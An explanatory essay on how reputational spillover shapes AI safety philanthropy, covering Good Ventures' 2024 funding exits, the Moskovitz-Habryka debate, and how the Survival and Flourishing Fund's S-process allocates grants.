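# Donor Reputation and the Funding of AI Safety Advocacy and Unconventional Groups

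## How a funder's other programs can limit what it supports

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Nonprofits do much of this work. They include research groups, policy institutes, campaigns, and organizations that run websites, offices and conferences for people in the field. Most earn little and depend on a few wealthy donors. Some of those donors give mainly to AI safety, while others also run large programs in global health, animal welfare or scientific research.

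A funder's other programs matter when an applicant is controversial. Suppose a group that protests outside AI companies' offices, and wants a legal halt to the training of more powerful systems, applies to two funders. One is a multi-cause foundation, which has large programs in several unrelated fields, and the other is a concentrated donor, who gives mostly to reducing risks from AI. Both think the protests would do some good. But someone at the foundation points out that a protester might say something offensive on camera, which could damage relations with a health ministry or state legislator who deals with the foundation's other grantees. The concentrated donor has no comparable programs in other fields to protect.

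Reputational spillover is the harm that one grant's bad publicity does to a funder's other programs or to other groups in the same field. Reputational latitude is the freedom to fund a controversial group because the donor has little else the controversy could damage.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It recommends grants to several donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A wider count of its public grants, which includes a general fund for global catastrophic risks, comes to about $400 million for 2025.

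AI is only part of Coefficient Giving's work. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion of giving across all fields in 2025 and lists past successes including malaria vaccine trials, laws that allow more housing, and better conditions for farm animals. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that the funder's giving is on track to reach $2 billion in 2026.

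The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is far smaller. It describes itself as a "virtual fund" because it collects applications and organizes their evaluation, and donors then make the grants. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives that round's total as $34.92 million, most of it for work on AI. SFF forecast $20–40 million for all its 2026 rounds combined, but the main round alone came to $63.64 million, with Moskovitz as a second funder.

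Tallinn's giving is not entirely concentrated on one cause. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change and animal welfare, at $2–4 million each.

The table sets these two beside four other funders. The figures for the other four are rough estimates.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | What else it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $400 million | over $1 billion | Global health, farm animals, housing, biosecurity |
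| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises wealthy donors, and runs some funds of its own |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million (main round) | Small climate and animal welfare rounds |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Animal welfare, democracy |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research in several sciences |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Life sciences, economic effects of AI |

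### A model of spillover

A short formula captures the foundation's worry:

net value to the funder = V − (p × s × W)

V is the dollar value of the good the grant does directly, beyond what the same money would do in the funder's next-best grant. W is the value of everything else the funder supports. p is the chance of damaging publicity, and s is the share of the other work it would destroy.

Suppose that for the protest group, V is $1 million, p is 2% and s is 10%. A foundation with $500 million of other work then expects to lose 0.02 × 0.10 × $500 million, or $1 million, which cancels the full value of the grant. A concentrated donor with $30 million of other grants expects to lose only $60,000, for a net gain of $940,000. The two funders can therefore reach opposite decisions even if they agree on every fact about the group.

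The expected loss depends on how controversial a group is, and hardly at all on how much money it gets. A grant worth $10 million easily justifies a $1 million expected loss, but a small grant may not, so the pressure against funding is strongest for small, unconventional groups. The risk also accumulates across a portfolio. If each of fifty grants has an independent 2% chance of a scandal, the chance of at least one is 64%. This gives a foundation a reason to stop funding a whole category of work instead of judging applications one by one.

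The model's weak point is s, because it is not obvious how a dispute about AI would hurt a malaria program. Good Ventures spends its founders' fortune, so bad press cannot cut off its income. Any harm would have to come through its effect on partners. Coefficient's farm animal work relies largely on corporate promises, and its housing grantees need votes in state legislatures, so executives and legislators who distrust the funder can make that work harder.

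Funding a controversial group can also hurt a funder's other programs by driving away outside donors. Coefficient Giving reports that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million in 2025, more than double the year before. Coefficient has set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. On the illustrative odds, that commitment alone adds $350,000 to the expected loss from funding the protest group.

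Hostile publicity is a real possibility. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. The organization replied that it devotes much of its work to science and technology because both have made people's lives far better. The reply suggests that other programs can also protect a funder, which the formula does not account for. It is hard to portray a backer of vaccine trials as an enemy of technology.

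A funder can also be linked to a group indirectly. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced an AI campaign called Humans First through a project of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, to early money from Open Philanthropy, and from there to Moskovitz. Tallinn has funded the same center through SFF. A scandal there could embarrass him as well, but it would put less other work at risk.

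So far these attacks have done no visible harm to the rest of Coefficient Giving's portfolio. Coefficient says it is significantly increasing its global health and farm animal giving in 2026, though the AI boom is also creating new philanthropic money, which could mask some losses. Even so, an s of 10% looks too high for a week of ordinary bad press, though it might fit a scandal involving a crime. If s is 1%, the foundation's expected loss in the example drops to $100,000 and it should approve the grant.

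### Costs outside the formula

The formula omits the donor's own time and stress. A controversial grantee brings calls from reporters and complaints from acquaintances, and a very rich person runs out of attention long before money. Moskovitz has described his energy as finite and written about his anxiety over retribution for his political work. This burden does not depend on W, since even a donor with no other programs can find a grantee exhausting. Delegation reduces it, and Tallinn delegates much of the judging to outside evaluators through SFF's S-process.

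Harm to other groups in the field is probably the bigger omission. If the protest group disgraces itself, a congressional aide may stop answering emails from every AI safety organization, including ones that neither funder supports. If those other organizations do work worth $1 billion a year and the same 2% and 10% apply, their expected loss is $2 million. The concentrated donor still calculates a gain of $940,000 and approves the grant, but the field as a whole has an expected loss of $1.06 million.

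Neither funder has to count that loss. A foundation that funds much of the field will bear some of it, because its own AI grantees are part of W, but it has no selfish reason to weigh the harm to other funders' grantees. A concentrated donor who cares about AI risk itself should count all of it, but nothing forces him to. Some of a funder's apparent latitude may only mean that other people bear the harm. A loud group could also help quieter ones by making them look reasonable in comparison.

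Coefficient has suffered this kind of harm itself. Many of its early staff sympathized with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. The Next Web reported that this association made the organization a target, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, concedes that the movement's name has "a lot of baggage".

A funder with a small W can still be cautious. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist community organization Lightcone Infrastructure and helped build the S-process, called SFF "risk averse" in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, founder of the funding platform Manifund. Habryka said that SFF's managers had blocked fast early grants to all advocacy organizations, which delayed money for about 25 groups. He guessed that the amount was between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka was planning a competing grant process at the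 time, which gave him a reason to criticize SFF. But if his account is right, the people who run a concentrated donor's process can be cautious for reasons unrelated to protecting other programs, such as those on malaria or chicken welfare.

### Who checks a donor

External scrutiny means checks on a donor by people the donor does not control. Journalists are the most visible of these people, but they cover philanthropy only sporadically. Boston Review's *Watchdogging Foundations* argued that the press barely looked at foundations and that the existing checks on them were failing. Public critics partly fill this gap, with mixed results. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group on the American right, put Moskovitz at the center of a supposed political network, and the Washington Examiner repeated the group's spending total. Critics like these can uncover a real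 conflict of interest, but they want to win a political fight and have little reason to ask whether a grant worked.

Regulators have firmer powers, which depend on the legal form a donor uses to give. American private foundations must file public tax returns that list their grants. People who give directly file no such return. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity's public return lists grants but doesn't show which account each came from. SFF has such an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and publishes its own table of grants and amounts.

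Legislators can also add pressure. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked organizations, advocacy groups and nonprofits for breaches of disclosure law, with attention to AI advocacy.

Co-funders are a useful check because they can refuse to join a grant. Tallinn was SFF's only funder in 2025, but about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million SFF recommended was in matching pledges. These pay out only as a group raises money from others, so someone besides Tallinn had to find the group worth supporting.

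The staff and grantees who know the most about how a donor behaves also have the most to lose by talking. Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* discusses a related worry, raised by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, that a foundation can compromise the independence of the groups it funds, for example by taking seats on their boards.

Moskovitz has remarked that people often say nobody scrutinizes Open Philanthropy "while engaging in an explicit act of scrutiny". Open Philanthropy does receive a lot of criticism, but its critics can still have very little control over it. Moskovitz also predicted that the effective altruism movement would again fail to catch its next scandal in time, because outsiders rarely have the clear proof they would need to remove someone powerful.

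### Whether donors should be accountable

Political theorists have debated the same trade-off for foundations in general. Rob Reich of Stanford University set out the main defense of foundations in a 2013 essay, and Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) quotes its two arguments. The first is that foundations support pluralism by paying for public goods that a government would not choose. The second is that they support discovery because they can run long, risky experiments that companies and elected officials avoid. Both arguments favor a donor who will back an unpopular protest group. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* accepts that independence from oversight makes it possible to pursue neglected approaches, but warns that any institution that escapes accountability deserves suspicion.

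Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, argued in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* that foundations have plenty of accountability, which he defined as vulnerability to other people's opinions and potential control. He wrote that they care about their reputations, the tax authority oversees them, and legislators can punish them. He worried more about wealthy individuals, because they need not disclose their giving and face none of the limits on lobbying that bind foundations.

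Kramer's reputational check works through the model's expected loss, p × s × W. Because this loss makes a foundation hesitate, it gives the public influence over the foundation. The public has little such influence over a donor with a small W.

Reich did not think this was a great loss. He replied in Boston Review that a foundation that protects its reputation "will be less willing to fail", and that an established name gives its leaders reasons to seek approval. He also argued that freedom from accountability shields good work from politicians, citing the fury over a federally funded award to the artist Andres Serrano and a Senate vote to cut nearly all political science research from the National Science Foundation's budget.

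Critics doubted that the freedom achieves much. *Watchdogging Foundations* observed that few people associate foundations with courage. Emma Saunders-Hastings, in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, accepted that pluralism and discovery might reduce the harm that plutocratic institutions do to a democracy, but she wanted ordinary citizens to share in both. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review called large-scale philanthropy an unaccountable form of power with or without a tax subsidy, so its argument also covers individual donors such as Tallinn.

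Reich said he did not know whether foundations really conduct bold experiments, and for that reason he wanted much more media coverage of them. This conflicts with his dislike of reputational pressure, since coverage is how reputations suffer. He can have both only if outsiders can learn what a grant achieved without making the donor afraid to try again. In practice, the donor would have to publish its reasons for a risky grant when making it, and the results afterwards, including failures. If a donor who fears no punishment publishes neither, a mistake can run for years and outsiders cannot tell it from an experiment.

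## Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work it had supported through Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz explained the decision in more detail than foundations usually do, spending hours answering critics under the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. He described bad publicity as one drawback of funding this work, but others he described had little to do with protecting health or animal programs.

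### What changed

The exits amounted to less than 5% of annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures did not close any program entirely and still planned to give more in its existing areas, but by default it would not add new causes in the near term. It explained that it had expanded quickly, that each new cause took its leaders' time, and that this had "stretched us too thin". It added that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's staff's, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

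Open Philanthropy's annual giving had nearly doubled in two years to more than $750 million, Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), so the exits probably came to less than $40 million a year, a modest sum for a funder of this size. Berger also wrote that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had become more involved, and that some decisions his staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input. Good Ventures had no full-time staff, so the leaders who were short of time were presumably Moskovitz and Tuna.

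Good Ventures did not publish a list of what it had dropped. Grantees and forum users pieced together most of it.

| Area | Change in 2024 | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalist community building | Funding ended, including for Lightcone Infrastructure | No change announced |
| Digital minds | Good Ventures declined to enter the area | Open to grants |
| Wild animals and invertebrates | Funding ended | No change announced |
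| Right-of-center AI policy | Good Ventures declined some kinds of advocacy | Open to a wider range, case by case |

Research on digital minds is the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it as a new area, so Good Ventures' withdrawal mostly prevented growth there, while the animal cuts ended existing support. Grants in the animal areas had paid for much of the recent work of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, including its publications on shrimp and farmed insects. Another funder, the Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but a few months after the announcement, other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still had no secure funding.

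Without a list, other donors could not easily see which gaps to fill, and several commenters asked for one. Moskovitz declined to discuss specific decisions because, he wrote, people used extra information as "additional attack surface area". He later said he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to debate every boundary. In this case scrutiny made a donor less open, because critics made it unpleasant for him to explain himself.

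### Moskovitz's reasons

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the dropped work and worried about their public reputation or about projects that seemed weird. Moskovitz replied that he thought all of the work was valuable in expectation. He first called the guess about reputation and weirdness basically right, but took that back when readers concluded that he cared only about bad press.

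He called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. He considered other resources, "energy, attention, stress, political influence", more finite than capital. He wrote that while Good Ventures was expanding, money had felt almost infinite, and he and his colleagues had assumed everything else was too.

When a founder's attention is scarce, small areas lose out first. Suppose a $100 million chicken welfare program takes 100 hours of a founder's time each year, and a $2 million shrimp program takes 20. The shrimp program uses ten times as much attention per dollar. Even if the shrimp program does twice as much good per dollar, the chicken program does five times as much good per hour of the founder's time. Moskovitz described insect welfare in similar terms, saying that it did not cost much money but that small areas like it kept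 accumulating.

Moskovitz wrote that the cuts fell on areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". He found it harder to give attention to areas he doubted. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it should take money from work on chickens, cows or pigs, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over. By contrast, he accepted the stress of his political work because he believed in it.

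He also felt responsible for what his grantees did, and he did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. But he could not know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust it by default. He first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but this failed because he could not predict well enough at the time of a grant whether it would turn out badly. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough, so he was left with broad exclusions.

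The rationalist community was the clearest case. Many of its members practice what they call decoupling, judging an idea separately from its associations, including the speaker's other opinions. Moskovitz thought this had turned into a kind of purity test, with the community welcoming people with fringe opinions so long as they held at least one view that was both true and unpopular. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the community, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). A funder who followed the spillover formula, V − (p × s × W), would approve any grant with a positive result, but Moskovitz was prepared to refuse some of those grants.

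### Why an intermediary gives little protection

One commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a large endowment to an independent organization, which would then choose its own grantees. If critics objected to a grant, Good Ventures could reply that it had no control over the choice. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing. Open Philanthropy's team told him that it was naive to expect critics to accept that reply, and he came to agree. He wrote that the world holds donors responsible for every grant that results from their decisions, even when someone else chooses the grantees.

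Moskovitz gave the example of Chesa Boudin, the progressive San Francisco district attorney whom voters removed in June 2022 (Fortune, 2025). Moskovitz wrote that people in the city knew him and his wife as Boudin's supporters and largely reviled them for it, although he had not voted for Boudin. The only link was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that supported Boudin in later years. A public statement explaining this helped only a little.

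The Boudin case makes p, the chance of damaging publicity, look very hard to estimate. It depends partly on what a grantee does years later with other people's money, which a funder cannot learn from a proposal. Leaving a field does not reduce p to zero either. Open Philanthropy turned its criminal justice program into an independent organization in late 2021. After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Fox News, a conservative outlet, was still carrying criticism of the funder's past donations to "defund the police" groups. If critics treat the areas dropped in 2024 the same way, the exits will reduce Good Ventures' exposure only slowly.

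Wytham Abbey is a more expensive example of spillover. Open Philanthropy recommended £17.3 million, about $23.2 million, to the Effective Ventures Foundation, a British charity, to buy, renovate and run this Oxford manor house as a conference venue. The charity bought it in April 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was making huge commitments to the field. Supporters of the purchase argued that a permanent venue would cut the cost of holding large events elsewhere. Critics considered it extravagant for a movement devoted to using money effectively.

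Berger, then co-chief executive, did not object to the purchase because he saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself. He later called this a personal mistake. The purchase became a symbol of hypocrisy and hurt the reputations of many people and organizations that had nothing to do with it. In the model's terms, he considered only his own organization's W and missed the harm to everyone else. He did not mention any damage to Open Philanthropy's vaccine or housing work.

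In 2024 Open Philanthropy asked the charity to sell the venue. Habryka saw the sale as reputation management and warned that it would leave other projects open to attack by any sufficiently large online mob. The Open Philanthropy employee who had evaluated the venue, however, said that the funder had adopted a stricter standard for this kind of grant after FTX collapsed, and that the running costs clearly exceeded the value of the events under that standard. The employee ranked publicity among the ten most important considerations but not the top three, and said it mattered mainly because some organizations might avoid a venue with a bad name.

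The same employee conceded that a better cost estimate would have led to a closer look at the wider publicity, and that this publicity would probably have been a moderately strong reason against funding. So the costs alone may have been enough to close the venue, but it might have closed even if it had been good value. The charity news outlet Civil Society reports that it sold for £5.95 million. The difference between the original grants and the sale price is not all a loss on the building, because the grants also covered renovation and operation, but Effective Ventures acknowledges that it sold the building for less than it paid.

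Moskovitz hoped that more donors would share both the blame and the work of making and defending decisions. One commenter doubted that this would protect the movement, because other funders might take less care over its reputation. News articles already called Lightcone's conference venue an effective altruist one, regardless of who paid for it. Moskovitz claimed only that having several funders could reduce some risks some of the time. Despite his doubts about intermediaries, he joined a Survival and Flourishing Fund round in 2026.

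### Habryka's objections

Habryka had a stake in the argument because his organization had lost its grants. He also told Moskovitz that he thought the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world". Moskovitz still conceded part of Habryka's argument.

Habryka denied that Good Ventures had simply chosen fewer priorities. He noted that Lightcone was no longer eligible for funding even though it worked on AI safety, the area Good Ventures wanted to concentrate on. He called the policy a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, and asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge each project by its effect on AI risk. Moskovitz answered that he had needed "broad strokes" to remove enough of the areas that were causing problems. Habryka thought this was a reasonable summary but that the original announcement should have been clearer about it.

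Moskovitz and Habryka also largely agreed that the decision had a chilling effect, making people avoid some ideas for fear of losing funding even where no rule forbade them. Moskovitz trusted Habryka's sense of the mood among Open Philanthropy's staff more than his own. He said he had not intended the chilling effect and would try to reduce it.

Habryka described how the caution spread in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be both low-risk and obviously so. A group with an odd reputation would fail this test even if it had a good answer to every criticism, because nobody would get the chance to give those answers. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. They had invited Open Philanthropy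 to record its own episode, and it sent a written response.

Habryka worried more about intellectual integrity. He argued that anyone who thinks carefully about a subject as complicated as AI risk will sometimes reach unpopular conclusions, and that a funder who avoids them will end up with worse thinking. He also believed that openness to such conclusions had attracted other donors, including Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, and that reducing it could therefore shrink the total money available.

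Moskovitz found this hard to believe. He had watched the movement become less appealing to other funders as its range of causes grew, and he thought a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. Both men relied mostly on their own impressions, but at least one funder, Tallinn, did not leave.

Moskovitz wrote that he had never expected to live by Habryka's values and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own". Another forum user, who admitted to knowing little of the background, argued that Habryka kept mistaking moral objections for timidity. The user said that people who find certain opinions racist and immoral sometimes talk about reputation just to avoid a long argument about racism. The distinction between moral objections and concerns about reputation matters when comparing donors, because a concentrated donor can find a grantee just as objectionable as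 a foundation does.

### Right-of-center AI policy

Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He blamed Moskovitz's involvement in the Democratic Party, and warned that billions of dollars were pushing AI policy toward partisanship. Open Philanthropy had funded conservatives before. In 2021, for example, it supported a criminal justice center at the American Conservative Union, which runs the CPAC conference. Habryka had a language model search the public list of 2024 grants and concluded that there were no American counterexamples to his claim that year, though he admitted the check was imperfect.

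Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, responded in late 2024. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy, but said the boundaries were fuzzy and very different from Habryka's description. Good Ventures still funded many people who worked with Republicans, such as fellows of the Horizon program. Open Philanthropy also regularly recommended right-of-center projects to other donors.

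Muehlhauser's main point was that there was enough money for right-of-center groups that could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, were available, but his team had searched for years and found only a few proposals that met its standard. He invited anyone who wanted to start or expand such a group to apply.

Habryka replied that Muehlhauser's team did not meet most of the people who could do this work because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He also thought that founders would avoid types of work they knew the biggest funder was reluctant to pay for. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, which left little for anyone it turned away. Muehlhauser rejected the figure, particularly for his own team, and Habryka granted that the share in AI policy could be substantially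 lower.

Both men could be right. A funder with a reputation for avoiding conservatives will receive few good conservative proposals, and no one can tell from their number how many groups people would have started under a friendlier policy. But Muehlhauser's team had been looking since well before the 2024 announcement, so it cannot explain the whole shortage.

In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider some of the work it had turned away. It was now open to grants on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future. Berger did not expect a huge difference in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then working more with other donors. His wording implies that Good Ventures had restricted right-of-center grants, even if more narrowly than Habryka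 claimed. He did not mention the rationalist community, wild animals or invertebrates.

### Was the foundation protecting its other programs?

The cuts would be an odd choice if Good Ventures mainly wanted to protect its health and animal grants from scandal, because some of them fell on animal welfare itself. The farm animal budget stayed the same size, and money from the abandoned strategies went to other work within it. Dropping shrimp and insect work may have protected the larger program by making the chicken campaigns look less eccentric, but Moskovitz's stated objection to insect work was that he was not convinced it was the best use of the money. One commenter also argued that wild animal welfare had become respectable, since its leading organization now looked to outsiders like an ordinary scientific research group.

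The exits also did not end funding for most of the controversial work. Another commenter pointed out that nearly all of the past year's hostile coverage of effective altruism was about areas Good Ventures was still funding, with Wytham Abbey as a possible exception. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention, and said only that he came from the "less is less" school of PR.

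Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks, which include risks from AI, over the next few years if it could find good enough grants. It planned this even though journalists were already questioning its influence over AI policy, which made AI safety the obvious candidate for a cut. Moskovitz wrote that AI safety deserved more of his scarce attention.

When he did describe spillover, he worried about its effect on the AI safety program. In the answer he later took back, he wrote that research on digital minds encouraged people to think that fears about AI depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He added afterwards that he cared about the moral question and hoped another funder would take it on. A donor whose grants are concentrated in AI safety has just as much reason to worry, because a mocking headline about robot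 feelings would hurt the field his other grants support.

These are Moskovitz's own explanations, and he said he was withholding details. Fear for the health and animal programs may have influenced him more than he said. Political influence, one of the resources he wanted to save, is useful for housing and foreign aid campaigns as well as AI policy.

Having many programs made Good Ventures more cautious, in large part because every sub-cause needed some attention from the same two founders. Berger warned that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might require their attention. A donor who works in one field has less to learn and is more likely to believe in its more unusual projects. Moskovitz similarly advised the rationalist community to find funders who sincerely believed in its way of doing things if it wanted freedom in how it used money.

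## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides and who checks it

Moskovitz resorted to broad exclusions partly because he did not trust others enough to let them choose grants in his name. Jaan Tallinn, by contrast, gives most of the judging to a changing panel of outsiders but keeps the right to overrule them. The panel does not vote on grants, so a group with one enthusiastic evaluator can do well even if the others are indifferent. This helps the kind of applicant that a multi-cause foundation tends to avoid.

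### Tallinn's money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and still advises it. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, develops the software and handles some of the grants, including those to businesses.

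The table adds up the rounds in each year, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later results.

| Year | Total from S-process rounds |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | $63.6 million (main round only) |

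The 2023 figure includes $9.62 million from a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn asked SFF to count. Other donors have joined some rounds, but Tallinn supplied all the money for the main rounds of 2024 and 2025. Every main round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded SFF's forecast, so Tallinn seems willing to add money when he likes what the evaluators find, though he could just as easily give less.

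Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities as a guide for the evaluators, who sometimes support work outside them. Since 2024 SFF has run two specialized panels alongside the main one. The Freedom Track looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to empower disadvantaged people. The main panel has six evaluators and the other two have three each, but all twelve can fund any eligible applicant.

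### From application to grant

An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) usually first needs a speculation grant, a quick grant from one of a group of people SFF calls Speculators. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, and each can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week. The program began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 it had about 40 Speculators and $20 million, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

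The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Most applications that no Speculator supported never reached the evaluators, so this figure is not an acceptance rate. An evaluator can add an unsupported application by hand but rarely does.

A Speculator's budget grows or shrinks depending on what the next panel thinks of the Speculator's grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, which leaves $150,000. By the next panel's estimates, that grant is as valuable as $33,000 would be if every dollar were as valuable as the best dollar in the round. Tallinn has chosen to replenish budgets at three times that value, so the Speculator gains $99,000 and has $249,000. A Speculator who wants a bigger budget therefore has to predict what the next panel will like. The panel gives its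 opinion within months, which is often too early to know whether the grant achieved anything.

The panel's members, called Recommenders, must skim every eligible application but need not study each one. In 2021 they gave each applicant three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value curve should bend between those points. They held several hours-long meetings to discuss the applications they disagreed on most, and could revise their numbers until the end of the last meeting.

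Tallinn draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he values letting each one direct another dollar. In the second 2021 round, the most favored Recommender directed about twice as much money as the least favored.

The software then simulates the giving. In 2021, the simulated Recommenders took turns giving $1,000 at a time until the money ran out. Each turn's money went to the group that the Recommender's own curves rated the best use of the next dollar, given what the others had already contributed. SFF adds up the results, and Tallinn can make final adjustments. SFF says he may also fund groups that the process did not endorse and talk privately with Recommenders as much as he likes.

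### One champion or two mild supporters

Suppose a round has $100,000, two Recommenders and two applicants. Ann loves the Campaign, a protest group, and values its first dollar at 7, while Ben values it at 0. Both mildly like the Institute, which writes policy papers, and value its first dollar at 4. For simplicity, every curve falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million, and Tallinn lets each Recommender direct $50,000.

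Ann gives her first $1,000 to the Campaign. After she has given it $50,000, another dollar to the Campaign is still worth 6.65 to her, compared with 4 for the Institute, so she gives the Campaign all her money. Ben gives all of his to the Institute.

A fund that averaged the two sets of curves would instead give the full $100,000 to the Institute and nothing to the Campaign. The Campaign's average starts at 3.5, while the Institute's starts at 4 and is still 3.6 after it has received all the money.

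| | Ann | Ben | Average | Grant under the S-process | Grant under averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Institute | 4 | 4 | 4 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Ben's indifference doesn't reduce the Campaign's grant, because he controls only his own share. The same would be true if ten more Recommenders agreed with him, as long as Ann kept her $50,000. But her share depends on Tallinn, and if he let her direct only $10,000, the Campaign would get $10,000. A controversial group therefore needs a strong supporter on the panel whom Tallinn trusts.

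SFF also applies a version of the averaging rule to part of its money. A simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender" uses the average of all the Recommenders' curves, and in 2025 it directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total. It funded only 31 of the 88 projects on the list, and about 42% of its money went to FAR AI (a technical research organization), the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. PIBBSS, a research network, received $1,014,000 in the round, including $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

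These figures fit the example, though they somewhat exaggerate the difference. Once a champion has given a group a million dollars, the group's next dollar is worth less on everyone's curves, including the average. A zero from the simulated Recommender may therefore mean only that the group already had enough.

The curves also favor groups that ask for more money. The value of the Institute's next dollar would fall by half after the first $100,000 if it admitted that it could use only $200,000, but by only a tenth if it claimed that it could use $1 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who was a Recommender in 2021, noticed this and advised applicants to ask for a lot of money. He also found that groups hardly needed a champion in his round. There was so much money that any one Recommender, given all of it, would have returned a substantial part, so a group often had to persuade only one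 of them that a grant was better than nothing.

### When a Recommender thinks a grant is harmful

The main danger here is what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them will act, and that person may be the one who is mistaken. If each of twelve Recommenders has an independent 10% chance of badly overrating a worthless group, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will. The loss is limited because each Recommender controls only a share of the budget, and discussion can correct some errors.

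The problem is worse for grants that could do damage. Ben might enter a 0 because he thinks protests are a waste of money, or because he thinks they will turn legislators against the whole field. In 2021, the software treated these two opinions the same way. Mowshowitz wanted Recommenders to be able to enter negative numbers that other Recommenders could see.

Recommenders checked one another partly through persuasion. They were free to fund groups that others considered harmful, but they listened to each other, and several groups that someone had initially wanted to fund received nothing. They also had an ultimatum as a last resort, which nobody used. Mowshowitz saw a lot of risk aversion in the process. Some applicants had associations that made people uncomfortable, and he concluded that it helped to keep anyone from complaining loudly. He did not think this was entirely bad, because a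 funder has to screen out bad actors, but he considered it far from a reliable way to judge accusations.

Recommenders have reason to be this cautious, because they have their own reputations and want SFF to invite them back. Mowshowitz expected that anyone who went badly out of line would get less money to direct and no further invitation. The spillover model in the first section would not predict this caution, because Tallinn had few other programs to protect. A concentrated donor who delegates can therefore lose some of his freedom to take reputational risks, since his evaluators may worry more about controversy than he does.

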